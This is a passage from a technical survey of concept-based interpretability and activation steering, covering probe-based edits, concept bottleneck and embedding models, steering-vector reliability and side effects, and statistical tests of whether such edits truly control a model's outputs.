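S_k(x) is the rate at which the class score rises as the state starts to move along v. The TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures for which S_k(x) is positive. If the zebra score would rise for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.8. A CAV can be fit even to random pictures, so the researchers refit each concept's CAV, typically 500 times, against different random sets. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

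A score of 0.8 is not enough to predict what an edit would do. It counts the pictures in which the zebra score rises, however slightly, so a tiny rise in every picture gives a perfect 1.0. It also leaves out the other classes. A step that raises "zebra" by 0.2 and "horse" by 0.5 lowers "zebra" by 0.3 relative to "horse". And it reflects only the initial slope. If moving the state a distance a changes the zebra score by 3a − a², the initial slope is 3 and a step of 1 raises the score by 2, but a step of 4 lowers it by 4. The method also doesn't define how far "not striped" is from "striped", or measure the causal concept effect, which is how the answer would change if someone altered the stripes in the picture itself.

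### The nearest state that satisfies a probe

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide a way to determine how far to move the hidden state. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from the hidden state, on a limited set of labelled examples. When a user sets a concept, the method searches for the nearest hidden state at which the probe outputs the chosen value, and the rest of the network computes the answer from that state.

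For a single concept and a linear probe, we can find that state by hand. The probe's logit is w·z + b, and the user wants it to be t. Moving at right angles to w would add distance without changing the reading, so the shortest route runs along w, and z′ = z + m w for some number m. The new reading must be w·z + m‖w‖² + b = t. Solving for m gives

z′ = z + (t − w·z − b) w / ‖w‖².

Suppose the "black bill" probe has w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and the state is z = (1, −1). The logit is 3 − 4 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. To reach a logit of 4, a score of 0.98, the logit must rise by 5. Since ‖w‖² is 25, m = 5/25 = 0.2. The state moves by mw = (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, −0.2), and the new logit is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4.

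A score of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit, the problem that led Koh and colleagues to their percentile rule. Laguna and colleagues avoid it by minimising a sum instead:

λ × (the probe's error on the wanted values) + (the distance from z to z′).

A computer can search for the minimum even when the probe is nonlinear or the user sets many concepts at once. The weight λ then determines how far a correction moves the hidden state, and choosing λ is as arbitrary as choosing a percentile. In tests on the AwA2 animal photographs, corrections helped at every λ tested, and the improvement was steeper at higher values.

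### States that the probe can't tell apart

As with the vectors of a concept-based model, many hidden states give the same score. In the example, (0, 1) and (5.6, −3.2) also give a logit of 4.

Let a species' total be 4z₁ − 3z₂. The total is 7 in the original state and still 7 after the correction, because 4 × 1.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 7. At (0, 1), which looks identical to the probe, it is −3. The probe has gone from "probably not a black bill" to "almost certainly a black bill", and the answer hasn't moved at all. In general, if the species gives the state's coordinates the weights a, the correction changes its total by

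(t − w·z − b) × (a·w) / ‖w‖².

The first factor is how far the reading has to move. The second depends on whether the answer uses the direction that the probe reads. This second factor is zero when a and w are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is larger, in which case marking the bill as black counts against the species. If several layers follow the edit, a also changes from one photograph to the next, so the edit's effect varies as it does in a CEM.

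The chest x-rays in the same paper suggest that this is a practical problem. The task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 attributes from radiologists' reports, which should almost determine the answer. A linear probe predicted the concepts from an ordinary network with an average AUC of 74.3 percent, about the same as the 74.4 percent of a CBM trained to predict them. Yet supplying the true values through the probe did not improve the ordinary network's predictions. The researchers suspect that those predictions didn't rely much on these attributes. The same kind of edit worked without retraining on the animal photographs, where each class has fixed attributes that help identify it.

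### Teaching the later layers to respond

Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned their networks for intervenability, training the layers after the edit to minimise

average of L_y(g(z′), y),

where g stands for those layers, y is the right answer and L_y the penalty for a wrong one. The earlier layers and the probe stay as they were. This resembles L_int, the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga later proposed for concept-based models, but a developer can apply it to a finished network with a small set of concept labels. In an experiment on artificial data, corrections still worked after the researchers cut that set to 0.5 percent of its original size.

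After fine-tuning, corrections to the x-ray network helped more than corrections to the CBM. The network's AUC for the answer before any correction also rose, from 78.9 to 80.8 percent. On artificial data with a complete concept list, the fine-tuned network responded to corrections about as well as a CBM. When the list was incomplete, the network did better because its hidden state still held the missing information.

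The researchers also tried training the network to make its hidden state easier for a probe to read, without training it on edits. With the incomplete list, corrections then helped less than in the original network. Evidently, making a concept easier to read doesn't make the network use it. The successful version, which was trained on edits, shows that the later layers can learn to respond to an edit. That is useful to a radiologist but reveals little about how the original network reached its answers.

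### Adding a vector to a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes hidden states for every token. Steering changes these states while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is a steering vector and α is its strength. Developers often compute v as a difference of means. They average the hidden states over texts that show a behaviour, such as politeness, and subtract the average over texts that don't.

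Unlike a concept score, the strength α sets how far the state moves rather than where it ends up. In the probe example, the correction moved the state by (0.6, 0.8) because the reading was 5 too low. Steering adds the same vector to every state, so a state whose reading was already 4 would end up at 9.

The features of a sparse autoencoder, which Concept Splitting used to find sub-concepts, offer something closer to a concept score. Each feature i has an activation f_i and a direction d_i. A user can clamp one activation to α, and the program rebuilds the state from the edited features. Because the rebuilding is imperfect, it then adds back the part of the original state that the autoencoder failed to capture. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

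h′ = h + (α − f_i) d_i.

So clamping also moves the state along one fixed direction, but by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was.

### Directions that detect well and steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, a small open language model. A second language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one gets 0 overall. For each concept, the researchers chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. They also measured how well each method detects the concept in text:

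| Method | Detection (AUC, %) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 92.9 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 93.8 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 94.2 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, original label | 69.5 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 91.7 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 94.0 | 0.098 |

In the table, the probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

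For example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. A perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Texts with and without the concept differ on average only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering with the probe also changes the second coordinate, which later layers may use for something unrelated. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar point about autoencoders, and steer with the directions that rebuild the state instead of those that detect features.

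Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, steering came close to the 0.615 that *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but prompting was still better. Some of the gain probably comes from keeping only the best matches and from using simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them, but bad labels clearly explain part of the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt its value in finished products.

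Other recent work finds the same gap between reading and steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures on medical questions, whereas *AxBench* tested topics and styles. The probe's confidence in a case had no correlation with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002). The paper estimates that 88 percent of the signal was shared with computations the task needed, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a signal for correct answers into a direction, and none consistently improved success on new questions. Its tests were small, with only 12 tasks for one of the methods.

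*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. In the middle of one Gemma model, a nonlinear probe could read five families of factual concepts, but the directions did not line up with the weights the model uses to choose its next token. Steering had no effect, much like the correction along (3, 4) in the two-coordinate example.

Probe quality may also matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a direction associated with giving in to the user from each of three models, whose probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction had no effect in the two models with lower-scoring probes, but it cut the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points in the third. Even the weakest probe was statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that removing a direction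 will change a model's answers. The paper acknowledges that three models are too few to set a threshold score.

### Why more strength isn't simply more of the concept

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what α does in a simplified model whose token logits are a linear function of the hidden state. Let p(y) be the probability of token y before steering and m_y the amount that one unit of strength adds to its logit. After steering,

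p_α(y) = p(y) e^(αm_y) / Σ p(y′) e^(αm_y′),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A token gains probability only while its m_y is above the current average. That average rises with α, because the tokens with the highest values take over, so most tokens gain for a while and then lose again.

Suppose a vector for joy adds 0 to the logit of "nice", 1 to "happy" and 2 to "ecstatic" per unit of strength, and the model chooses only between these three words:

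| Strength | "nice" (%) | "happy" (%) | "ecstatic" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 26.8 | 59.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 93.9 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength near 2. By 5, the model outputs "ecstatic" almost every time. The peak also depends on the starting probabilities, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for the next. The researchers found the same rise and fall in eleven real models.

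At extreme strengths, the prompt no longer affects a real model's output. The model's last step rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so when αv is much larger than everything else, only v is left. Between zero and these extremes, the probability that a text shows the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply, then leveling off.

The paper also proves that, for small α, the model's loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to α², and concludes that steering always degrades performance. This is almost bound to be true in the paper's setting. The model already matches the probabilities in its training text, so any change makes the match worse, including changes that a user asked for. The decline in *AxBench* is more worrying because answers followed the user's instructions less and less well as the steering strength increased, whichever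 method was used.

### The same vector can push two prompts in opposite directions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. The same thing happened with photograph C in the CEM example, where marking the bill as black lowered a species' total when it should have raised it.

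Their results suggest one cause. To build a vector, a developer averages the differences between many pairs of hidden states, one with the behaviour and one without. Steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions. When they didn't, the average presumably fit many of the individual prompts poorly. A developer can check how similar the directions are before steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises tests from 2024 in which a significant share of inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Adding instructions for or against the behaviour weakened the effect of steering. Vectors generalised best when the model already tended to behave as intended, which is when a user needs them least.

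### What else changes

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. The researchers built a vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, in each of three language models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For these vectors, the researchers found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, generated about 128,000 answers per model, and had another model rate every answer on all 67 behaviours.

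Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale across the whole range of steering strengths. Random vectors moved it by about 0.007 points, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Some of these changes are hardly faults, since a more concise answer can't also explain more. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation, but roughly half of the side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern.

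Side effects were not always symmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. This undermines the common safety check of comparing the angle between two vectors, because the angle is the same in both directions. Such comparisons explained at most 23 percent of the variation. A better method, which estimates how a vector's effect spreads through the later layers, correctly predicted whether the main side effects would be increases or decreases in 68 to 78 percent of cases. Developers can use it to choose which side effects to test for, but they still need to run the tests.

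Some side effects would surprise a user more than a change in length. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), vectors meant to reduce made-up answers had a modest effect on those answers but also shifted the political opinions that models agreed with. The shift ranged from 25 percent to the right to 28 percent to the left, depending on the model. The standard tests had already excluded any setting that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, so excluding such settings isn't enough to catch these shifts.

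A different kind of edit can limit some of the damage. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the hidden state within a plane instead of adding a vector. This largely preserved accuracy on standard benchmarks at every angle, though smaller models did worse at some angles. Those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model could keep its scores while the political slant or thoroughness of its answers changed.

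### A handle or the model's own variable

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when a vector reliably makes a model refuse requests, this shows only that the output changes with α, and so that the vector can be used to control the behaviour. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's variable for refusal, which would be something the model itself computes and then uses to decide whether to refuse. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model wouldn't normally take.

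Suppose a network recognises the black-billed cuckoo partly by its bill and partly by the leaves around it. A user fits a "black bill" direction from photographs that mostly show cuckoos in trees, and the direction ends up pointing towards leaves. Moving the hidden state along this direction raises the cuckoo score in woodland photographs, so it seems to control bill colour. But when the user tries it on a photograph of a black-billed gull over the sea, the network's prediction shifts away from the gull.

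A steering vector may not be unique, either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a direction u has no effect on the later layers, then v and v + u have the same effect, so no behavioural test can show which is "the" politeness vector. The argument holds approximately for small edits. In the two-coordinate example, (3, 4) is such a direction.

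Their experiments are less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors and found almost no difference in ratings for traits such as formality. But the added vectors changed the model's token logits by 54 to 105 percent as much as the original steering did, so the ratings must not have captured much of the change. In another test, two vectors about 123 degrees apart had similar effects on sentiment, but this could also mean that neither had much effect.

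Joshi and colleagues list evidence that would support the stronger claim. The vector should work across different kinds of text and affect only a limited part of the hidden state, and edits to it should combine with the model's other computations as edits to the concept would. Few studies provide this evidence. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally, roughly half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported.

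They also discuss the opposing view that interpretability research should aim for methods that succeed on well-chosen practical tasks, whatever the vectors represent. That seems right for a developer who wants politer answers to the kinds of questions already tested, for whom a handle is enough. They reply that success on a test is weak evidence about new conditions unless the test rules out other explanations, such as the leaves in the cuckoo photographs.

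A scalar CBM uses its "black bill" score, even if other information leaks into it. With a steering vector, it is unclear whether the model uses the direction or what the direction represents.

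## Tests of whether the control is real

Nobody can read a concept embedding, so a developer has to test what an edit controls. Some tests change the concept inside the model, and others change it in the photograph. Most can give a reassuring result for reasons other than real control.

### Supplying true values

The standard test is the intervention curve, which some models fail. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on pictures of clothing, using eight concepts that don't determine the answer. The CBM classified 91.2 percent of the pictures correctly, while a linear classifier given the true concepts reached only 60 percent. As the researchers replaced the CBM's predicted concept values with the true ones, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

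If the curve rises, the answer responds to the concepts, usually in a helpful direction. But the curve can rise even when a CEM has leakage or corrections make the answer worse for some photographs.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports two figures. "Error correction" is the share of wrong answers that become right, and "collateral damage" is the share of right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model names 70 of 100 birds correctly, and corrections fix 12 answers and spoil 5. Error correction is then 12/30, or 40 percent, and collateral damage is 5/70, or about 7 percent. The paper also repeats the test with shuffled concepts, keeping the number of positive labels per image the same. If shuffled concepts helped as much as real ones, the improvement could not come from what the concepts mean.

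The curve also depends on where the model starts. *When Lower Harm Misleads* splits the average improvement in loss into three parts:

improvement = I(Y; C_S | X) + K₀ − K₁.

The first term is the information that the true values of the corrected concepts, C_S, add to the photograph. K₀ is how far the uncorrected predictions fall short of the best possible ones, and K₁ is the same for the corrected predictions. Suppose the true values add 0.3. A model with K₀ = 0.1 and K₁ = 0.1 improves by 0.3, while one with K₀ = 0.5 and K₁ = 0.2 improves by 0.6, even though its corrected predictions are worse. A steep curve can therefore mean that the model made poor use of the photograph before correction, so developers should also compare models' accuracy after correction.

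A good curve on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. Skirzyński and colleagues left foot shape out of the concept list for their artificial robots. For robot types absent from training, a CEM's embeddings still encoded foot shape, but in a form that a model trained on the familiar types could not decode.

### Supplying wrong values

*Concept Embedding Models* also ran the opposite test, setting randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value on CUB and CelebA, with five training runs per model. The CEM lost little accuracy when a few values were wrong, while hard and soft CBMs lost much more. With more wrong values, the CEM's accuracy fell too, but the hybrid CBM's hardly changed. The paper counts the CEM's small initial loss as robustness, because even experts make mistakes.

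Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on CUB, CelebA and AwA2 and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared a CBM, a CEM and their own LDCBM, a CBM trained to keep its internal features organised by concept. On CUB, the models' starting accuracies were 65.3, 68.8 and 68.7 percent respectively. LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM when every concept was set to the wrong value, and gained more when every concept was set to the true value. They argue that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both kinds of edit, so they read the CEM's smaller loss as a sign of bypassing. Both papers plot these results as curves, and Huang and colleagues trained each model only once.

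*Concept Embedding Models* suggests that the CEM resists errors because the vector for the wrong value still carries information about the answer. Huang and colleagues object to this kind of mechanism, in which information bypasses the concept values. The papers agree more about how the mechanism works than about whether it is desirable.

A small drop in accuracy after one or two concept scores are set to wrong values can't show how much a model relies on its concept scores. For example, two hypothetical models could give the right species the same lead over its closest rival, with the lead coming entirely from four concepts in one model and mostly from information that the scores don't affect in the other.

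| Concepts set wrongly | Lead from concepts alone | Lead mostly from other information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −4 | 5 |
| 4 | −8 | 4 |

Both models still give the right answer when one concept value is wrong, the first because the three correct values outweigh it. Only the second is still right when all four are wrong. To tell the models apart, an experimenter therefore needs to set many concepts to wrong values, or measure the right answer's lead as well as the accuracy.

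A more decisive test would replace all the concept values with those of another species. Randomly chosen wrong values may not describe any real bird, in which case there is no species the model should predict. But if a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo and every concept is set to its value for a crow, a model that relies on the concepts should predict "crow", while one that bypasses them should still predict "cuckoo".

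A different kind of test suggests that concept scores only partly control a CEM's answers. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct a CEM's answers from its concept scores alone and could not. The embeddings held the missing information about the species. But the falling curve in *Concept Embedding Models* shows that the scores matter too.

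Whether resistance to wrong values is good depends on the user's purpose. It protects a careless birder when the photograph clearly contradicts the edit. But if the model has confidently misread the photograph, the same resistance weakens a valid correction. For "what if" questions, resistance is a failure, because the user means to contradict the photograph.

### How the features behind a concept are organised

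Huang and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't involve editing. Each filter in a layer of the image network responds to some visual pattern, and the test measures how strongly each filter's activity in one layer correlates with each concept label. A program then sorts the filters into 16 groups whose members tend to respond to the same photographs.

Group coherence (GC) measures whether the filters in a group favour the same concept. The program matches each group to the concept it correlates with most. It then divides each filter's correlation with that concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept, and averages these ratios within each group and across groups. If a "black bill" group has three filters with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.5, its coherence is 0.83.

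Concept coverage (CC) measures whether the filters relevant to a concept are in one place. If ten filters correlate well with "black bill" and four of them are in its main group, coverage for that concept is 0.4. The Concept Integrity Score combines the averages:

CIS = √(GC × CC).

| Model on CUB | GC | CC | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 |
| CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 |
| LDCBM | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 |

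The CEM's filters mostly agree within groups, but the filters for any one concept are scattered across groups. Huang and colleagues associate higher integrity scores with stronger responses to edits. The comparison between LDCBM and the CEM fits this, but the plain CBM's results don't. On all three datasets, LDCBM's gain from true concept values only approached the CBM's, although the CBM had a lower integrity score. On CelebA, the CBM's score was the lowest of the three models.

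The proposed explanation is also doubtful. The paper suggests that editing a concept works better when the edit reaches the right filters, but the filters come before the concept scores in the network, so replacing a score doesn't change them. Any link between the filters and how well an edit works would have to come from what the label predictor learned during training.

The score also changes with the number of groups. For LDCBM on CUB, it fell from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64. Huang and colleagues describe their evidence as an association and warn that a high score may reflect shortcuts or concepts that occur together. The score may help developers diagnose a network, but it can't replace a test that edits concepts.

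### How much of the answer comes from absent concepts

If a model names a cardinal because of its crest, an explanation that lists "red plumage" may be accurate about the bird but misleading about the model. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure how much each concept contributes. On CUB, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and record how far the output moves. The concept's share is

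share of concept j = (change from j) / (sum of the changes from all concepts).

In a standard CBM, 58.4 percent of the total came from concepts labelled absent, even though the model predicted 97.7 percent of concept labels correctly. In the researchers' own model, CCW-Net, 8.7 percent came from concepts labelled absent. These are averages over ten training runs.

Absent concepts can produce the 58.4 percent figure even if each one matters little, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one bird. If 100 absent concepts each moved the output by 0.05 and 12 present ones each moved it by 0.3, the absent ones would account for 58 percent of the total. CCW-Net's low figure comes partly from its design. It represents each concept as a vector whose length is the concept score, so training shrinks the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, and a zero vector contributes nothing to the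 answer.

Rountree and colleagues also developed "alignment losses", which train a model to base its output on the concepts that are present. They tested these on an aircraft simulator and a driving game, and measured the share of the effect that came from present concepts. With 16 numbers per concept, the losses raised this share by 8.1 percentage points in the aircraft task and 11.8 in the driving game. With only one number per concept, the changes were −0.9 and +2.4 points. This kind of training therefore seems to work better when each concept is a vector rather than a single number. The CUB result is not evidence for or against this, because that version of CCW-Net used one number per concept and no alignment losses.

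Better explanations may also conflict with control. One of the alignment losses penalises the model if its output changes when the program switches an absent concept to "present". This protects against a user who wrongly reports a black bill, but it also trains the model to keep its output the same when a user asks what it would predict if the bill were black.

When the researchers corrupted 10 percent of the aircraft labels, the share from present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, but concept accuracy hardly changed.

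For models with a separate path around the concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much of the prediction comes through the concepts. Their Concept Channel Importance (CCI) averages how much the concepts reduce the model's loss on their own and how much they reduce it when added to the other path, then divides by the reduction from both together. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 50 units, the other path alone by 70, and both together by 80. Adding the concepts to the other path then reduces the loss by 10 more units, so the concepts are credited with (50 + 10)/2 = 30 units and the other path with the remaining 50. The CCI is 30/80, or 0.375.

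The researchers could raise the CCI by switching off the other path more often during training. On clothing pictures with a complete concept list, models with a higher CCI gained more from corrections. A CEM is harder to measure this way because the concept and the extra information share the same vector.

### Whether a score responds to the right part of the picture

A birder who corrects a model's "black tail" score has looked at the tail, but the model may have based that score on the head. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a concept predictor local if it uses only the part of the picture needed to recognise the concept.

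The first experiment used artificial images of triangles and squares in which each shape was independent of the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. CBMs, CEMs and ProbCBMs all reached perfect accuracy. A program then searched for changes to the image outside a concept's region that would move the concept's score as far as possible. The score moved by an average of 1.00 (the maximum possible) for a seven-layer CBM, 0.72 for a CEM and 0.64 for ProbCBM.

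In a test on CUB, a black patch covered either the relevant part of the bird or an unrelated part. A local predictor should respond strongly to the first and hardly at all to the second.

| Model on CUB | Change in score, relevant part covered | Change in score, unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

None of the models passed. Covering the tail affected the "tail colour" score about as much as covering another part did. The paper suggests that CEMs and ProbCBMs can reduce locality problems, which fits the results on artificial images. But on CUB their scores changed little, which means they barely depend on whether the relevant part is visible. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the figures the same way, and found the same insensitivity when they covered bird parts in their own CEM tests.

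CUB's species-level labels encourage this behaviour, because a network that recognises the species can predict every concept label from the species alone. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations for individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. They argue that a model can score well above that only by predicting typical features of the species that aren't visible in the photograph. This is a little too strong, since some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. But agreement rose only to about 84 percent for the annotations that annotators were most certain about.

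To limit such shortcuts, the researchers computed each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy with which a classifier could predict species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to the 37.5 percent that the best classifier reached from the photographs' own concept annotations. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on patches showing the head.

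Predicting a hidden tail from the head isn't always a mistake, since a birder might do the same. But if the "black tail" score mostly reflects the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. When a birder corrects the score to describe the tail itself, the correction means something different from the scores the predictor learned from. A model that passes a locality test avoids this mismatch, but the test doesn't show whether the predicted label depends on the score at all.

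### Changing the concept in the picture

The most direct comparison is between changing the score and changing the bird. Changing the bird gives the causal concept effect:

effect = average of [f(picture with the concept) − f(same picture without it)].

An experimenter could repaint a yellow bill black in a photograph, then compare the effect on the model's output with that of setting the "black bill" score to 1 for the original photograph. If repainting raises the cuckoo's total by 4 and the score edit raises it by 3.8, the edit is a good substitute for the real change in that photograph. If the score edit raises it by only 0.5, the model responds to the black bill mostly through something other than that score.

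In a further run, the experimenter can measure that route by giving the model the repainted picture while holding the "black bill" score at its original value. If the total still rises by 3, three quarters of the effect doesn't depend on the change in the score. In a CEM, some of that portion may come from changes in the two vectors.

A model may rank concepts correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, therefore includes a measure called order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their reference effects. The same check would suit score edits. For example, if repainting the bill has an effect of 4 and repainting the wing an effect of 1, score edits with effects of 2 and 0.5 are too weak but correctly ordered.

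*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes tests for language models that copy the value of one part of the model from a run on a changed input into the original run. If that part represents the concept, the output should change as expected from the concept's role in the task. With this method, researchers don't have to choose an artificial value for the edit.

Making the changed input is the hard part. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that concepts can depend on one another, so an experimenter needs a reliable model of those dependencies. For example, removing a patient's smoking habit might also remove the cough, so an experimenter who leaves the cough in place is testing something different.

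The program that makes the change can itself cause the effect being measured. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) tested six systems that score surveillance videos for unusual events. Their generator reconstructed each video's features with selected content missing. Removing events and their outcomes changed the scores of all six systems far more than removing the same number of random elements, although both changed the features by about the same amount.

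The researchers then trained another generator to make the edited features differ from the originals. With this generator, the scores depended on how far the features had moved rather than on what was missing. Even with the better generator, the two kinds of removal had indistinguishable effects unless an earlier component was trained with a particular objective. The researchers therefore don't claim that their edits remove a concept. A repainted bill needs a similar control, such as an equally large change to a part of the picture unrelated to the concept.

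### How certain a test result is

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the result of an intervention test as an estimate of an average. The experimenter must state which inputs and edits the average covers, because the result can depend heavily on both. In one test, a simplified network gave the same answer as the original 99.0 percent of the time when each internal value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped. Agreement fell to 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Similarly, a model that handles one correction well may not handle twenty.

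For a result between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives the number of tests needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ the permitted chance of being wrong. A margin of 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence requires 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400.

This bound holds only if the experimenter chooses n in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good will be wrong with probability greater than δ. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, whose margins remain valid at every check. The simplest version gives a margin of 10.9 points after 738 tests, compared with 5 points for the fixed-n bound. A version that adapts to how much the results vary reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

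The same paper covers two other common situations. An experimenter can reasonably focus on edits that seem likely to fail if the final average gives those edits less weight. For example, if "black bill" corrections are tested twice as often as planned, each should count half as much. An experimenter who tests all 112 concepts and reports the best one also needs a stricter standard, and the simplest way to set it is to divide δ by 112.

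Finding no clear difference between two models doesn't show that they are equivalent. *When Lower Harm Misleads* called two models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for each difference lay within 0.0005 of zero, a limit the researchers set in advance. Their intervals for the ultrasound models accounted for variation from the choice of test images but not from the randomness of training, so a single trained CEM can have a very precise test result even if another training run would produce a model that responds differently.

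*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses similar statistics to test whether a model's output depends on a concept at all. One version tests whether the output still depends on the concept once the other concepts are known, which helps separate "black crown" from "black throat". The test accumulates evidence as it runs and reports a dependence when the evidence value reaches 20, the threshold for a 5 percent false-positive rate.

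None of these methods can correct for a poorly chosen test. Asiaee notes that a precise estimate doesn't show that the measure captures the right causal structure.

### Which test fits which kind of control

| Meaning of control | Most relevant tests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer responds | Supply true and wrong values; measure the share of the prediction that comes through the concepts | Whether the response fits the concept's meaning |
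| The answer moves as the concept warrants | Supply another species' values; compare the score edit with a change to the picture | Whether the changed picture is realistic |
| Nothing else changes | Compare the other concepts and outputs before and after the edit | Changes in anything the experimenter did not measure |
| The effect is predictable across inputs | Report the spread of effects, the answers spoiled and the harm along different correction paths | Inputs and edits outside the test |
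| The effect survives unfamiliar inputs | Correct concepts in noisy pictures and against new backgrounds; check that scores respond to the right part | Other kinds of unfamiliar input |
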